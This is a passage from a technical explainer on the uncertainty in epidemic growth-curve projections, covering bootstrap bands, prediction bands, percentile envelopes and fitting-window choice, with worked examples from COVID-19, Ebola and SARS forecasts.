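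The bootstrap nearly agrees with the chi-square method here. In just under 1 per cent of simulated data sets, however, cases grow exponentially or faster, and no finite K fits. Counting these as infinite leaves the upper limit near 45,000. Discarding them as failed fits, which software may do without warning, lowers it to roughly 36,000. An upper bound on K would also hide the problem, because estimates would pile up at the bound.

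Linear propagation gives a standard error of 23 per cent for the total on day 30 and 34 per cent for the final size, so the near-term projection is less uncertain.

According to Cowan and Lista, the covariance matrix and its simple rules can be trusted when the data are plentiful and no true parameter value lies at the edge of its allowed range. With few data, the rules hold only in special cases such as the straight line above. Comparing the linear band with a bootstrap is a quick check, and if they differ noticeably, it is better to drop the linear band.

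But agreement between the methods does not show whether the curve is right. Standard errors describe how much the estimates would vary if someone repeated the measurements, assuming the curve and the data errors are correct. A poor fit does not automatically widen them. Cowan and Lista point out that underestimated data errors both raise chi-square and make the parameter errors too small.

A close fit does not guarantee an accurate projection either. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the made-up epidemic's new cases on days 1 to 10, with no noise added, comes within 2 per cent of every count. It projects 1,681 new cases on day 24, with a 95 per cent band of about 1,120 to 2,520 if the counts have errors of 10 per cent. The actual number is 498 because the epidemic is logistic and has just passed its peak, which the analyst could not have predicted from the ten counts.

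### Bands for the curve and bands for future counts

The bands so far describe where the curve is likely to run. Future counts will also scatter around the curve, so a band for counts must be wider. In the log-line example, the variance of a future count is s² + 0.1². One day past the last count, this raises the standard error from 0.068 to 0.121. At 14 days, it rises only from 0.206 to 0.229, because most of the uncertainty by then comes from the slope.

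Confusing the two bands therefore does the most harm at short horizons. Even if the model and the errors were right, a 95 per cent band for the curve would contain the next day's count only 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who judged the model by that count might reject a good fit. Fourteen days after the last count, the same band would contain 92 per cent of counts.

To get a bootstrap band for future counts, the analyst adds simulated reporting noise to each refitted curve on each future day, then takes percentiles. For cumulative cases, the analyst has to add the noise to the daily counts before summing them, so that it accumulates in the total.

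Published terms do little to distinguish the bands. Chowell and colleagues define a 95 per cent "prediction interval" from percentiles of the refitted curves alone, which makes it a band for the curve. In their graphs, the refitted curves are grey, and separate cyan lines show the predictive uncertainty around them. Their 95 per cent intervals for the US mpox epidemic contained all 32 weekly counts, which suggests that the software does include the noise in the counts.

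### Day-by-day percentiles and whole curves

Most envelopes come from taking percentiles separately for each day. This can badly misrepresent daily new cases if the simulated epidemics peak at different times.

Suppose five equally likely curves have the same shape as the made-up epidemic, each peaking at 500 new cases a day, but the peaks fall on days 13, 18, 23, 28 and 33. On day 23, one curve is at 500, two are at 393 and two are at 210, so the median is 393, and it is never higher on any other day. A plot of only the daily median would therefore show a peak about a fifth too low, even though every curve reaches 500.

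*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with an imaginary island where only the arrival date of a virus is unknown. The daily percentiles suggested a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infected people, but every simulated outbreak peaked above 4,000.

They then checked three sets of projections that Danish researchers had made for COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2020, each under different assumptions about social distancing. If a curve's peak were no more extreme than its other points, about 25 per cent of peaks would lie above the 75th percentile for their day. The actual shares were 38 per cent in the best case, 54 in the moderate case and 67 in the worst. These projections came from a compartmental model with parameters drawn from published studies and expert opinion, but the same problem affects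 refitted growth curves.

Percentiles computed day by day are more accurate for cumulative cases. Once the cumulative curves have levelled off, they no longer cross, so the percentiles of the total on a late day are the percentiles of the final size. Juul and colleagues also found daily percentiles accurate where the curves do not cross.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the quantity of interest for each curve before taking percentiles. For hospital planning, that quantity might be the height of the peak or the chance of a long period of pressure. In the worst-case Danish projections, fewer than 1 per cent of curves had at least 400 admissions a day for 40 days in a row.

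Juul and colleagues propose ranking entire curves. In one version, a program draws 50 curves at random, marks the area they span, and gives a point to every curve in the full set that stays inside that area throughout. After 100 such draws, the curves with the most points are the most central, and the envelope is the area spanned by the top half of the ranking. Other versions rank curves by the height of their peaks or give more weight to the near future. The envelope depends on the ranking rule, and the researchers say the merits of each rule still need thorough study. The phrase "the central 50 per cent of curves" is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst names the rule.

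### Italy's first wave

In *Mathematical prediction of the time evolution of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, Ciufolini and Paolozzi (2020) recorded the date of the turning point for each simulated curve and the day when new cases would fall to about 100, which they treated as a substantial reduction.

The curve was an error function with four parameters, a + b erf(cx − d), where x is the day. It had fitted China's running total well. A fit to Italy's total from 15 February to 29 March 2020 gave a turning point of 25 March and a projection that new cases would fall to 100 a day on 22 April.

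To estimate the uncertainty, they multiplied each of the 41 daily counts up to 26 March by a random number from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They added up the altered counts to get a new running total, refitted the curve, and noted the dates of the turning point and the fall to 100 cases, repeating the process 150 times. The standard deviation was 1 day for the turning point and 2.3 days for the fall to 100 cases. Doubling these figures gave 22 April ± 4.6 days for the fall to 100 cases, and they put the probability that it would happen between 17 and 27 April at 95.4 per cent.

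The procedure differs slightly from a parametric bootstrap because it adds noise to the reported counts, which already contain errors, rather than to the fitted curve. But adding the noise before summing the counts gave the simulated totals properly correlated errors.

They also estimated the uncertainty by fitting the curve to the data up to 16 March, then up to 17 March, and so on to 29 March, which gave 14 estimates of each date. The standard deviation was 3 days for the turning point and 6 days for the fall to 100 cases, more than twice the figures from the simulations. The estimates fluctuated less as data accumulated, and the last seven had about half the spread.

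Ciufolini and Paolozzi considered the simulations more robust and quoted the narrower range. This has some merit, because the earliest of the 14 fits had 13 fewer days of data than the last and were bound to scatter more. But the successive fits also reflected whether new counts kept following the same curve, which the simulations left out. The two error estimates differ by a factor of 2.6, and quoting the smaller one needs a stronger argument than this.

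On 22 April, Italy reported 3,370 new cases, about 34 times the projected 100. The official total rose from 183,957 on 21 April (Italian Ministry of Health, *Covid-19*, 2020) to 187,327 on 22 April (Italian Ministry of Health, *Covid-19, situation report update at 22 April 2020 18.00*, 2020). New cases did not come close to 100 until 23 June, when there were 122, the fewest since 26 February (Blitz Quotidiano, *Coronavirus, 122 malati e 18 decessi*). That was 62 days, or 27 simulated standard deviations, after the projected date. The wider two-sigma range from the 14 fits, 12 days either way, would also have ended too early, on 4 May.

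One weakness was the assumed 10 per cent error, a rule of thumb meant to cover things like day-to-day changes in the number of swabs. Doubling it would have roughly doubled the range, to about nine days either way, which is still far too narrow. The larger problem was that the simulated errors were independent from day to day and so mostly cancelled out over 41 days, unlike errors from a steady change in testing.

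The average number of swabs rose from about 9,000 a day before the end of March to about 50,600 afterwards, which led Ciufolini and Paolozzi (2020) to revise their projection in *An improved mathematical prediction of the time evolution of the Covid-19 pandemic*. Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus, bollettino del 22 aprile* also links that day's increase partly to the large number of swabs. But the increase in testing explains only part of the projection's error. On 21 April, there were 41,483 swabs and 2,729 new cases. At the same rate, 9,000 swabs would have found about 590 cases, about six times the projected level. They would probably have found more, because laboratories with few tests use them on the patients most likely to be infected.

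Much of the remaining gap must come from the shape of the decline. All 150 simulated curves were error functions, which make daily cases rise and fall symmetrically about the peak, but Italy's daily cases fell much more slowly than they had risen. The simulations varied the curve's height, width and timing but not its shape, so the envelope didn't include differences between types of curve. Ciufolini and Paolozzi mention that a four-parameter logistic, which is also symmetrical, gave very similar results.

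The envelope also left out any change in transmission after 26 March, whether from control measures, public behaviour or chance. The paper says that the predictions do not account for swab numbers, social distancing or epidemiological studies, and it warns readers not to assume that precautions can end on the projected date. These caveats are sound, but the 95.4 per cent probability takes none of them into account.

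The researchers repeated the fit with deaths and took the result as confirmation, because both dates came only four days later. But deaths follow cases, and they had fitted both with the same symmetrical curve over the same weeks, so a slow decline would have made both projections wrong. More simulations would not have helped either. With 150, the standard deviation of 2.3 days was already accurate to about 6 per cent, and a million would only have given a more exact value for the same narrow range.

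## Where the fitting window ends

Analysts usually end the fitting window at the latest reliable count. Whether the data up to that point can project the final size depends mainly on how far the epidemic has progressed. On a logistic curve, the final size K slows growth only through C/K, the fraction of the final size reached so far. While that fraction is small, almost any large K gives nearly the same counts.

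### Two curves that agree for ten days

The table compares the made-up epidemic with a logistic curve. Both start from 100 cases, but the curve has a final size of 100,000 instead of 10,000 and a growth rate of 0.195 per day instead of 0.2.

| Day | Total, final size 10,000 | Total, final size 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 267 | 265 |
| 10 | 695 | 699 |
| 15 | 1,687 | 1,831 |
| 20 | 3,555 | 4,712 |
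| 30 | 8,030 | 25,800 |
| 40 | 9,679 | 71,000 |

The totals stay within 1 per cent of each other for the first ten days, and both grow at an average rate of 0.194 per day. By day 10, the smaller epidemic's growth rate has fallen by 7 per cent, because its total has reached 7 per cent of K. The larger epidemic's growth rate started 2.5 per cent lower but has fallen by only 0.7 per cent.

Daily counts do not separate the curves any better. Suppose the new cases on days 1 to 10 fall exactly on the first curve and have Poisson errors, which usually understate the scatter in real data. Switching to the second curve then raises chi-square by only 0.26. With five more days of counts, the rise would be about 23, enough to rule out the second curve. But a curve with a final size of 20,000 and a growth rate of 0.194 would still raise chi-square by less than 2.

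The near future is much less uncertain. An analyst who stops at day 10 and picks the wrong curve will overestimate day 15 by 9 per cent, an error that a hospital could probably tolerate.

### The effect of one count

The three-point formula from the section on minimising chi-square shows how strongly the final size can depend on the last count. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, rewrite it with a "growth metric", which for three equally spaced totals C₀, C₁ and C₂ is

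G = C₁/C₂ − C₀/C₁

The final size is then

K = C₀ + (C₁ − C₀)² / (C₁G)

G is zero when growth is exactly exponential. When growth is faster than that, G is negative and no logistic curve passes through the three totals. Early in an epidemic, G is a small difference between two ratios. For days 0, 5 and 10 of the made-up epidemic, it is 0.3848 − 0.3742 = 0.0106. If the last total is 2 per cent too high, the first ratio falls to 0.3772 and G to 0.0030, and the projected final size rises from 10,000 to about 34,700. If it is 3 per cent too high, G is negative and the formula has no valid solution.

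The next table repeats the calculation for later windows, each with totals from its first, middle and last days.

| Days used | K if the last total is 2% too low | K if the last total is 2% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 5,800 | 34,700 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 9,290 | 10,800 |
| 0, 15, 30 | 9,730 | 10,280 |
| 0, 20, 40 | 9,790 | 10,210 |

Near the true curve, one extra case in the day-10 total raises the projected final size by about 520 cases, while one extra case in the day-30 total raises it by fewer than two.

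Prasse and colleagues show that this amplification grows at least exponentially with the time left until the turning point, and conclude that accurate long-term predictions are possible only after the turning point. The boundary seems less sharp in the table, where a 2 per cent error has an effect of 8 per cent or less when the window ends on day 20, three days before the turning point. Real counts have larger errors, so the analyst has to wait longer.

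They also fitted logistic curves to the first COVID-19 waves in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa, ending each window a third of the way through the wave, before its peak. The curves fitted the past data well, but their projections were useful for only about four days and levelled off too low. Prasse and colleagues suggest that limited early testing may explain the low final sizes. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* reports that early COVID-19 estimates also depended heavily on the last data point before the peak and on how countries reported their cases.

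### The limit set by chance

Even perfect reporting would leave some uncertainty, because infection involves chance. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) worked out how precisely the final size could be estimated in that case. One of their models has no recovery and is essentially the logistic curve with random infections.

A rough version of the argument starts from the rate of new infections, rC(1 − C/K). Early on, a small change in K changes the logarithm of that rate by C/K² per unit of K. The information each new case gives about K is the square of this, C²/K⁴. Adding it up over the first m cases gives about m³/(3K⁴), so the smallest possible standard error, as a fraction of K, is

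√(3K²/m³)

The number of cases needed therefore grows as K to the power 2/3. Cases grow almost exponentially from the first infection, so they reach that number after about two-thirds of the time to the peak.

In the made-up epidemic, K^(2/3) is 464 cases, which the curve passes on day 8. The standard error of K is then still larger than K itself. It falls to 10 per cent on day 18, when the total reaches around 2,700 cases. This assumes that the analyst knows the growth rate in advance. Estimating it from the same cases roughly doubles the error.

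Analysts should also expect the limit to be higher in practice. In an epidemic of 10 million cases, K^(2/3) is about 46,000, less than half a per cent of the total. Chance variation averages out over that many cases, but a drift in testing does not. If the growth of the counts has an uncorrected error of 2 per cent, a slowdown of half a per cent can't be detected, however many cases there are.

*Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* finds that chance can make the final size of a small outbreak very uncertain, even if the forecaster knows the transmission and removal rates exactly. In an outbreak that starts from one case and is already dying out, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds its mean unless the removal rate is at least 2.41 times the transmission rate. This uncertainty matters when there are only a handful of cases, but very little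 when there are several thousand.

Since the final size is the only parameter in their models that is hard to estimate, Baek and colleagues suggest using outside information about it. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* uses outside information about the turning point instead, for Zika in Brazil. Mosquitoes become scarce there from May, so the paper assumes a turning point before May 2016 and tries several dates. The projected final size settles as data accumulate, and it gets closer to the estimate from the full data as the assumed date approaches the real one.

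In the made-up epidemic, if the analyst knows that the turning point will fall on day 23, a logistic curve through the totals for days 0 and 10 gives the right final size. A 2 per cent excess in the day 10 total raises that estimate only to about 10,400. But assuming a turning point three days too early gives a final size of about 6,000, and assuming one three days too late gives about 17,000.

### Daily refits in early 2020

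Milan Batista, whose MATLAB program appeared earlier, refitted a logistic curve to the worldwide total of COVID-19 cases each day in February 2020, when almost all reported cases were in China. With data up to 11 February, the projected final size was about 55,000 cases. The next day the total jumped by about 15,000 because officials in Hubei had begun counting patients diagnosed from symptoms and chest scans without a laboratory test. By 25 February the projected final size was 83,700 ± 1,300.

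Batista dated the peak of new cases to 8 or 9 February, so the window had already reached the turning point when the definition changed. The backlog accounts for roughly half the increase in the projection. No fitting method could have predicted the backlog, and the errors assigned to the earlier counts did not cover it.

The later estimate was meant for the whole world, but it was close for China, where Batista's next fit gave 81,000 ± 500. From 20 February the world total had been rising almost linearly, by about 873 cases a day, and a single logistic curve could not describe both the slowing growth in China and the new growth elsewhere.

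Batista then fitted the rest of the world separately. Data up to 11 March gave a final size of about 90,000, and data up to 13 March gave 380,000. This fourfold increase from two more days of data is a clear sign that the counts did not yet determine K. Batista called these estimates very questionable. By 30 March, Italy alone had passed 100,000 cases, more than the first estimate.

A stable projection is weaker evidence that they do. Batista suggested that an outbreak is under control once the daily forecasts converge. The forecasts for South Korea seemed to converge, moving from a range of 7,500 to 8,500 on 4 March to 8,050 ± 70 about a week later. Yet the logistic fit by Castorina and colleagues later that month gave 8,506, which exceeds Batista's figure by more than six times the quoted margin.

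### Error by stage of the curve

Finished outbreaks allow a more systematic check. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (Tátrai and Várallyay, 2020) fitted data from Chinese regions where the first wave was over, using the first 10 days of each outbreak, then the first 11, and so on to the end. When the window ended around day 10 or a few days later, the fitted final size was typically 10 to 50 times too large. It then converged within 10 to 20 days.

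They judged a fit without knowing the outcome by dividing the fitted final size by the latest count. This ratio, R (not the reproduction number), starts high and falls towards 1 as the outbreak ends.

| Ratio R | Error in the fitted final size |
|---|---|
| Well above 3 | Too high by a factor of 5 to 30, or more |
| Between 2 and 3 | Too high by a factor of at most 2 |
| 2 | Too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 |
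| Below 2 | Moderate |

These factors do not carry over directly to an ordinary logistic curve. Tátrai and Várallyay fitted

C(t) = K(t/t_c)^p / [1 + (t/t_c)^p]

which is logistic in the logarithm of time. Its total starts as a power of time, not an exponential, and its turning point comes at (p − 1)/(2p) of the final size, which is always less than half. For p = 5 it comes at 40 per cent. If new cases really rise and fall symmetrically, a fit that matches the turning point will overestimate K by a quarter, which may explain part of the error at R = 2.

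The rule also did poorly on outbreaks still in progress. On 27 March 2020, the fit for Brazil gave a final size of 5,288 and a ratio of 1.55, which the rule puts in the most reliable range. Brazil had more than a million reported cases by the end of June. The fit for the United States gave a final size of 272,177, which the country passed in early April, and a ratio of 2.68. Spain's ratio of 5.18 marked its fit as unreliable, but its projected final size of 340,216 was only a third above the 255,547 cases reported by the end of the first lockdown.

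Tátrai and Várallyay apply the lower ranges only once a fit has passed the early stage when it hugely overestimates, and they assume that testing and behaviour stay the same. An analyst in the middle of an epidemic may not know whether either condition holds. The finished outbreaks were all in one country, where strict controls ended them within weeks. The projections for Brazil and the United States were too low, as were those of Prasse and colleagues, so dividing every early estimate by a standard factor would have made some of them worse.

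A flexible curve does not remove the difficulty. *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* describes Richards curves that closely matched the 2020 case totals in two Brazilian states. The São Paulo curve put the peak on 28 August and the final size at 2,276,152 cases. The paper calls such estimates "highly unrealistic" because an epidemic may not follow the curve after the last fitted count.

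### Ebola in Liberia and SARS in Toronto

The logistic curve did better on the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia. One compartmental model projected that 27 per cent of people in greater Monrovia would catch the disease if control measures did not improve. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues responded in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (2014) by fitting a logistic curve to 26 of Liberia's running case totals, starting on 18 June. The curve levelled off at about 5,000 cases, with a 95 per cent range of 4,574 to 5,445, and matched the next 14 reports well.

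The logistic growth curve correctly showed that the epidemic was slowing. The compartmental model had six parameters estimated from ten observations, and Chowell and colleagues suggest that it did not capture a recent fall in transmission. But Liberia eventually counted about 10,700 cases, twice the logistic projection and far outside its range, partly because officials later added older cases that were missing from earlier reports. The researchers had also fitted the curve to cumulative totals by least squares, which usually makes the range too narrow.

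The window ended near the fitted turning point. Chowell and colleagues calculate the reproduction number as (1 − C/K) times its initial value and find that it fell from 2.4 to 1.3 by 1 October. Those figures imply that the total had reached about 46 per cent of the fitted K by then. In Sierra Leone and Guinea, where the epidemic was at an earlier stage, the projected final size kept rising as they added data.

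Liberia also shows a danger of using outside information about K. The obvious upper limit, its population of 4.4 million, was hundreds of times too high. Chowell and colleagues argue that the number of people at risk changes during an outbreak as behaviour and control measures change, so an analyst cannot look it up in a census.

A much later window worked better for Guinea. Liu and colleagues used data up to May 2015, about half a year after the turning point, and estimated a final size of 3,916, with a range of 3,865 to 3,967. The eventual count was about 3,800, so the estimate was only 3 per cent too high, though its range was still too narrow to include that count.

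Recognising the turning point also takes time. New cases in the second phase of Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak peaked on 24 May. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* gives the following Richards-curve fits to data ending on successive dates.

| Last day of data | Fitted final size | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 | 200 to 247 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241 to 302 |
| 31 May | 253 | 244 to 261 |
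| 6 June | 249 | 247 to 250 |

The first estimate was 10 per cent below the last, and its range narrowly excluded the last estimate. According to the paper, the turning point became detectable only on 31 May, a week after it happened. An earlier turning point, on 25 March, took ten days to detect. The advice to wait until after the turning point is therefore sound, but in practice it means waiting at least a week beyond it.

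### What can be learned first

Some features of an epidemic can be estimated well before its final size. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, simulated an SIR epidemic observed through daily tests, with modest random errors. They began with a wide range of possible values for each quantity and calculated how much more probable the true value became as data arrived. Formally, their measure is the average of

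ln P(true value given the data) − ln P(true value before the data)

A value of 3 means that the true value has become about 20 times more probable.

By the time the epidemic peaked, the initial growth rate, the height of the peak and its date had all passed that level, but the reproduction number and the final size were still poorly determined. The growth rate could be estimated soonest because early counts depend on the difference between the infection and recovery rates. Many pairs of rates give the same difference, so the recovery rate could be estimated well only during the decline, when there were few new infections to obscure it.

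When all the observations came before the peak, raising their number from 10 to 40 over the same period did little to improve the estimates, but extending that period helped considerably. Milder outbreaks were generally harder to learn about than severe ones, even though they had more days of data before the peak.

A logistic curve assumes that cases will fall as fast as they rose, so its peak height and growth rate determine its final size. Daily cases peak at rK/4, where r is the growth rate and K is the final size, so a peak of 500 with a growth rate of 0.2 means a final size of 10,000. Its projection seems more certain because of this assumption. In the SIR model that Case and colleagues used, the speed of the decline is undetermined until there are data on it.

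### Slowed or stopped

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, make a more general argument from COVID-19 in Spain. They add a group for people in lockdown to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter lockdown at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, so the share still mixing freely settles at p/(p + q). While few people have been infected, the lockdown brings about a peak only if

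R₀ × p/(p + q) < 1

where R₀ is the basic reproduction number. Otherwise the epidemic slows to a lower rate of exponential growth and continues until it runs short of susceptible people. Active cases bend away from their first exponential path in both situations, so a bend alone is not evidence that a peak is coming.

In Castro and colleagues' fit to Spanish data, a small change in p determines whether active cases peak or keep growing. With the fitted values, an infection rate of 0.425 per day, a removal rate of 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007, growth falls from about 0.40 to 0.02 per day but never stops. If p is 0.002 instead, active cases peak about two months after the lockdown begins. Yet 18 days into the lockdown, when the fitted data ended, the two versions differ by only about 7 per cent.

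Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020. Only 26 per cent of the parameter values compatible with the data led to a peak, and the possible dates for that peak varied widely. The real peak came around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the real peak is not a test of the 26 per cent figure.

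The end of the epidemic was still hard to predict after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the projected dates for active cases falling below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on late October.

They then repeated the exercise with error-free simulated counts. The possible trajectories still diverged, and 3 per cent of them peaked although the simulated epidemic was not under control. Castro and colleagues conclude that better data alone would not solve the problem. This is right in practice but somewhat overstated mathematically, because their fit still allowed for random errors of unknown size and used an approximate solution of the model. Exact counts from a known formula would determine its parameters, just as three exact totals determine a logistic curve.

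The sensitivity to small errors carries over to growth curves, as the 2 per cent example shows. But the threshold between slowing and stopping does not exist on a logistic or Gompertz curve, because both have a ceiling and must eventually flatten. A logistic fit to the same Spanish data would have put the probability of a peak at 100 per cent. Castro and colleagues point out that such curves cannot represent an epidemic that slows without stopping, or a plateau lasting for months. Leaving out this possibility can make the curves' projected ranges look narrower. An analyst can include it by also fitting a curve without a ceiling, such as the generalised-growth curve.

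Forecasters sometimes predict a turning point correctly. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that new cases in Shanghai would turn on 13 April, and they did. But three days is within the short horizon that Castro and colleagues accept, and one success does not show how often similar forecasts fail.

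### Probabilities before the turning point

Castro and colleagues recommend giving only the probabilities of different outcomes, as weather forecasters do. Doing so is more honest than giving a single date or total, but before the turning point the probabilities can depend heavily on assumptions that cannot be tested against the counts.

For the made-up epidemic's totals on days 0, 5 and 10, with independent errors of 5 per cent, an exponential curve raises chi-square by only about 0.05. Because that curve never levels off, even a 68 per cent range for the final size has no upper limit. To calculate probabilities, the analyst has to state which final sizes seemed plausible before seeing the data. If those sizes run from 5,000 to a million, all of them fit the three totals almost equally well.

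The chance of a final size below 50,000 is about 5 per cent if the analyst treats every number in the span as equally likely, but 43 per cent if the analyst treats each doubling as equally likely. Both calculations use the same counts, and neither starting assumption is unreasonable. Castro and colleagues tried other starting assumptions for Spain and found that less realistic ones gave less consistent predictions.

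Probabilities for the next few days depend much less on such choices, because the plausible curves are still close together. *Multivariate phenomenological models for real-time short-term forecasts of hospital capacity for COVID-19* describes forecasts for Belgium in the spring of 2020 that took advantage of this by extending no more than ten days ahead. The forecasters used different growth curves for different phases of the epidemic. While the data could not yet distinguish a curve with a peak from one without, they used the two as best and worst cases. The curve with a peak gave better forecasts from 10 April, after new admissions had stabilised. Five-day forecasts were generally better than seven- or ten-day ones, but all three did about equally well with the Richards curve, which the forecasters adopted once they had enough data.

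## Where the fitting window begins

The fitting window usually ends at the latest reliable count, but the analyst has to choose where it begins. A longer window averages out more of the noise in the counts, but it may include days when the epidemic grew at a different rate, for example before a lockdown or a new variant.

### A change in growth halfway through

Suppose that daily new cases grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per day for ten days and 0.1 per day after that, with the rate changing midway between days 10 and 11. The logarithms of the counts then lie on two straight lines that meet at the change. If u is the number of days since the change, negative for earlier days, and the logarithms are measured from the point where the lines meet, the log count is 0.2u before the change and 0.1u after it.

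On day 20, an analyst who assumes steady growth fits one straight line to all 20 logarithms. Its slope is 0.15, the average of the two rates, and it passes 0.25 below the meeting point. On day 34, 14 days after the last count, u is 23.5. The fitted line gives 0.15 × 23.5 − 0.25 = 3.275, while the true log count is 0.1 × 23.5 = 2.35. The difference is 0.925, so the projection is too high by a factor of e^0.925, or about 2.5.

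A line fitted to the last ten days has the right slope on average, so its projection is unbiased, but it is noisier than a projection from 20 days. If each count has an independent error of 10 per cent, the earlier formula for a straight line gives a standard error in the projected logarithm of 0.206 for ten days and 0.094 for 20.

| Days fitted | Average overshoot on day 34 | Standard error of the logarithm | Typical error of the logarithm |
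|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | none | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| Last 10 | none | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Last 12 | × 1.13 | 0.166 | 0.208 |
| Last 15 | × 1.58 | 0.128 | 0.478 |
| All 20 | × 2.52 | 0.094 | 0.930 |

The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. A five-day window is too short to determine the slope well, and a 20-day window includes too much of the old growth. The 20-day fit also has the narrowest 95 per cent range, which typically runs from about 2.1 to 3.0 times the true value.

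In this example the analyst could notice the problem, because chi-square for the 20-day line averages 59 with 18 degrees of freedom, and the residuals tend to be negative at both ends and positive in the middle. If the counts had errors of 30 per cent, chi-square would average only 23, which is unremarkable, but the projection would be just as biased.

A long window is still better if growth has barely changed. With errors of 10 per cent and a fall in growth from 0.2 to 0.18, the ten-day and 20-day windows have the same typical error, about 0.21. If growth changes by less than that, the 20-day window has the smaller error.

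*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) derives a general limit on forecast error with the same two parts, one that shrinks as the window grows and one that increases with the share of old data. The best window without old data starts exactly at the change, but a little old data can help. In the example, adding day 10 to the last ten days lowers the typical error from 0.206 to 0.188. But the analyst rarely knows when growth changed. For an S-shaped curve, a short window may also contain too little of the bend to determine the final size.

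### Five windows in China and Italy

Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, fitted logistic curves to COVID-19 totals over five windows. They chose the windows to separate the days before control measures took effect from the days after, because such measures change how fast the disease spreads.

They judged each fit by its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For any level, such as 5,000 cases, one can compare the share of reported totals at or below it with the share of the curve's totals at or below it. The distance is the largest difference between the two shares at any level, so it lies between 0 and 1. The test rejects the curve if the distance is above a certain threshold.

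| Days fitted (approximate) | Distance, China | Distance, Italy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| 1 to 14 | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| 8 to 14 | 0.575 | 0.550 |
| 15 to 30 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| 1 to 30 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| Threshold | 0.233 | 0.304 |

For China, both windows that ended on day 30 passed. For Italy, every window that ended by 23 March 2020 failed. But the distance fell to 0.150 when Alberti and Faranda extended the 30-day fit to 30 March, and to 0.100 when they extended it to 2 April.

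The last day of the window mattered much more than the first. Leaving out the first two weeks of a 30-day window increased the distance for China and slightly reduced it for Italy. Leaving out the first week of a 14-day window had the same mixed effect. These results give no general reason to discard the early days.

Some of the improvement with longer windows comes from the way the test works. The thresholds correspond to about 68 days for China and 40 for Italy, roughly the whole record in each country. A seven-day fit therefore had to match weeks of data that it had not used, while a 30-day fit had already used much of the data in the test. (The Chinese distances are all multiples of 1/40, which suggests a comparison of 40 points there too. The threshold would then be 0.304, and every verdict would stay the same.)

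The thresholds are doubtful. Alberti and Faranda call the test exact, but it is exact only if the observations are independent and the curve was fixed without looking at them. They had fitted the curve to many of the same totals, which makes the distance smaller than it would be for a curve fixed in advance. The totals are also far from independent, because each one includes all the earlier ones.

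The test can also pass a curve that runs many days late. Both the reported totals and the curve only rise, so the distance is the longest delay between one reaching a level and the other reaching it, divided by the number of days compared. Over 40 days, a curve of exactly the right shape that runs 12 days late has a distance of 12/40, or 0.300, and passes. In the made-up logistic epidemic, that curve would give 476 cases on day 20 instead of 3,555. Passing also does not guarantee a good projection, because the test covers only days already counted.

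To show the uncertainty of each fit, Alberti and Faranda raised and lowered the last total in the window by 30 per cent and refitted the curve. The resulting range was generally widest for the early windows. In the made-up epidemic, the same change gives final sizes from about 3,900 to 81,000 when the curve is fitted to the totals for days 0, 10 and 20, and from about 6,300 to 14,700 for days 0, 15 and 30.

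This is a useful stress test, but the range has no stated probability of containing the true value. The shift is also unrealistic for a running total late in a wave, because lowering the day-30 total by 30 per cent would put it below the total for day 25. Because the method changes only the last count, it cannot show how much the projection depends on early days with a different growth rate.

### Windows compared by their forecasts

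A more direct approach is to try several window lengths and see which gives the best forecasts. *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* (Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared windows of 9, 10 and 11 weeks for forecasting the 2022–2023 mpox outbreak one to four weeks ahead, in seven countries and worldwide. It chose 11 weeks because that window performed best overall.

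Eleven weeks was also the longest window they tried, so a longer one might have done better still. They chose it using the same outbreak they then used to evaluate their models, so the reported accuracy is probably slightly too high. Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) chose ten weeks in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, as a compromise between having enough observations and limiting the influence of old data and sudden changes.

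Much shorter windows can suit models that assume a constant transmission rate for a few days at a time. *TW-SIR* tested windows of 3 to 29 days on COVID-19 data with a compartmental model. The best length was seven days for China and South Korea, six for Brazil and Germany, five for France, and four for Italy and Spain. A four-day window covers only part of the weekly reporting cycle, so it is risky for other data. *Stochastic network epidemic model and particle filter* (2026) estimated a changing transmission rate in simulated data more accurately with a window length of 5 than with 20, but shortening the window below 10 improved accuracy only slightly.

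*Generalized additive model integrating multi-source data for short-term influenza forecasting in Shenzhen* reports higher R² values for longer windows: 0.49 to 0.66 with 28 weeks of data, 0.58 to 0.78 with 52 weeks, and 0.74 to 0.85 with 78 weeks. Influenza returns every year, so a window of more than a year includes data from an earlier season, which isn't available when fitting a growth curve to a new outbreak.

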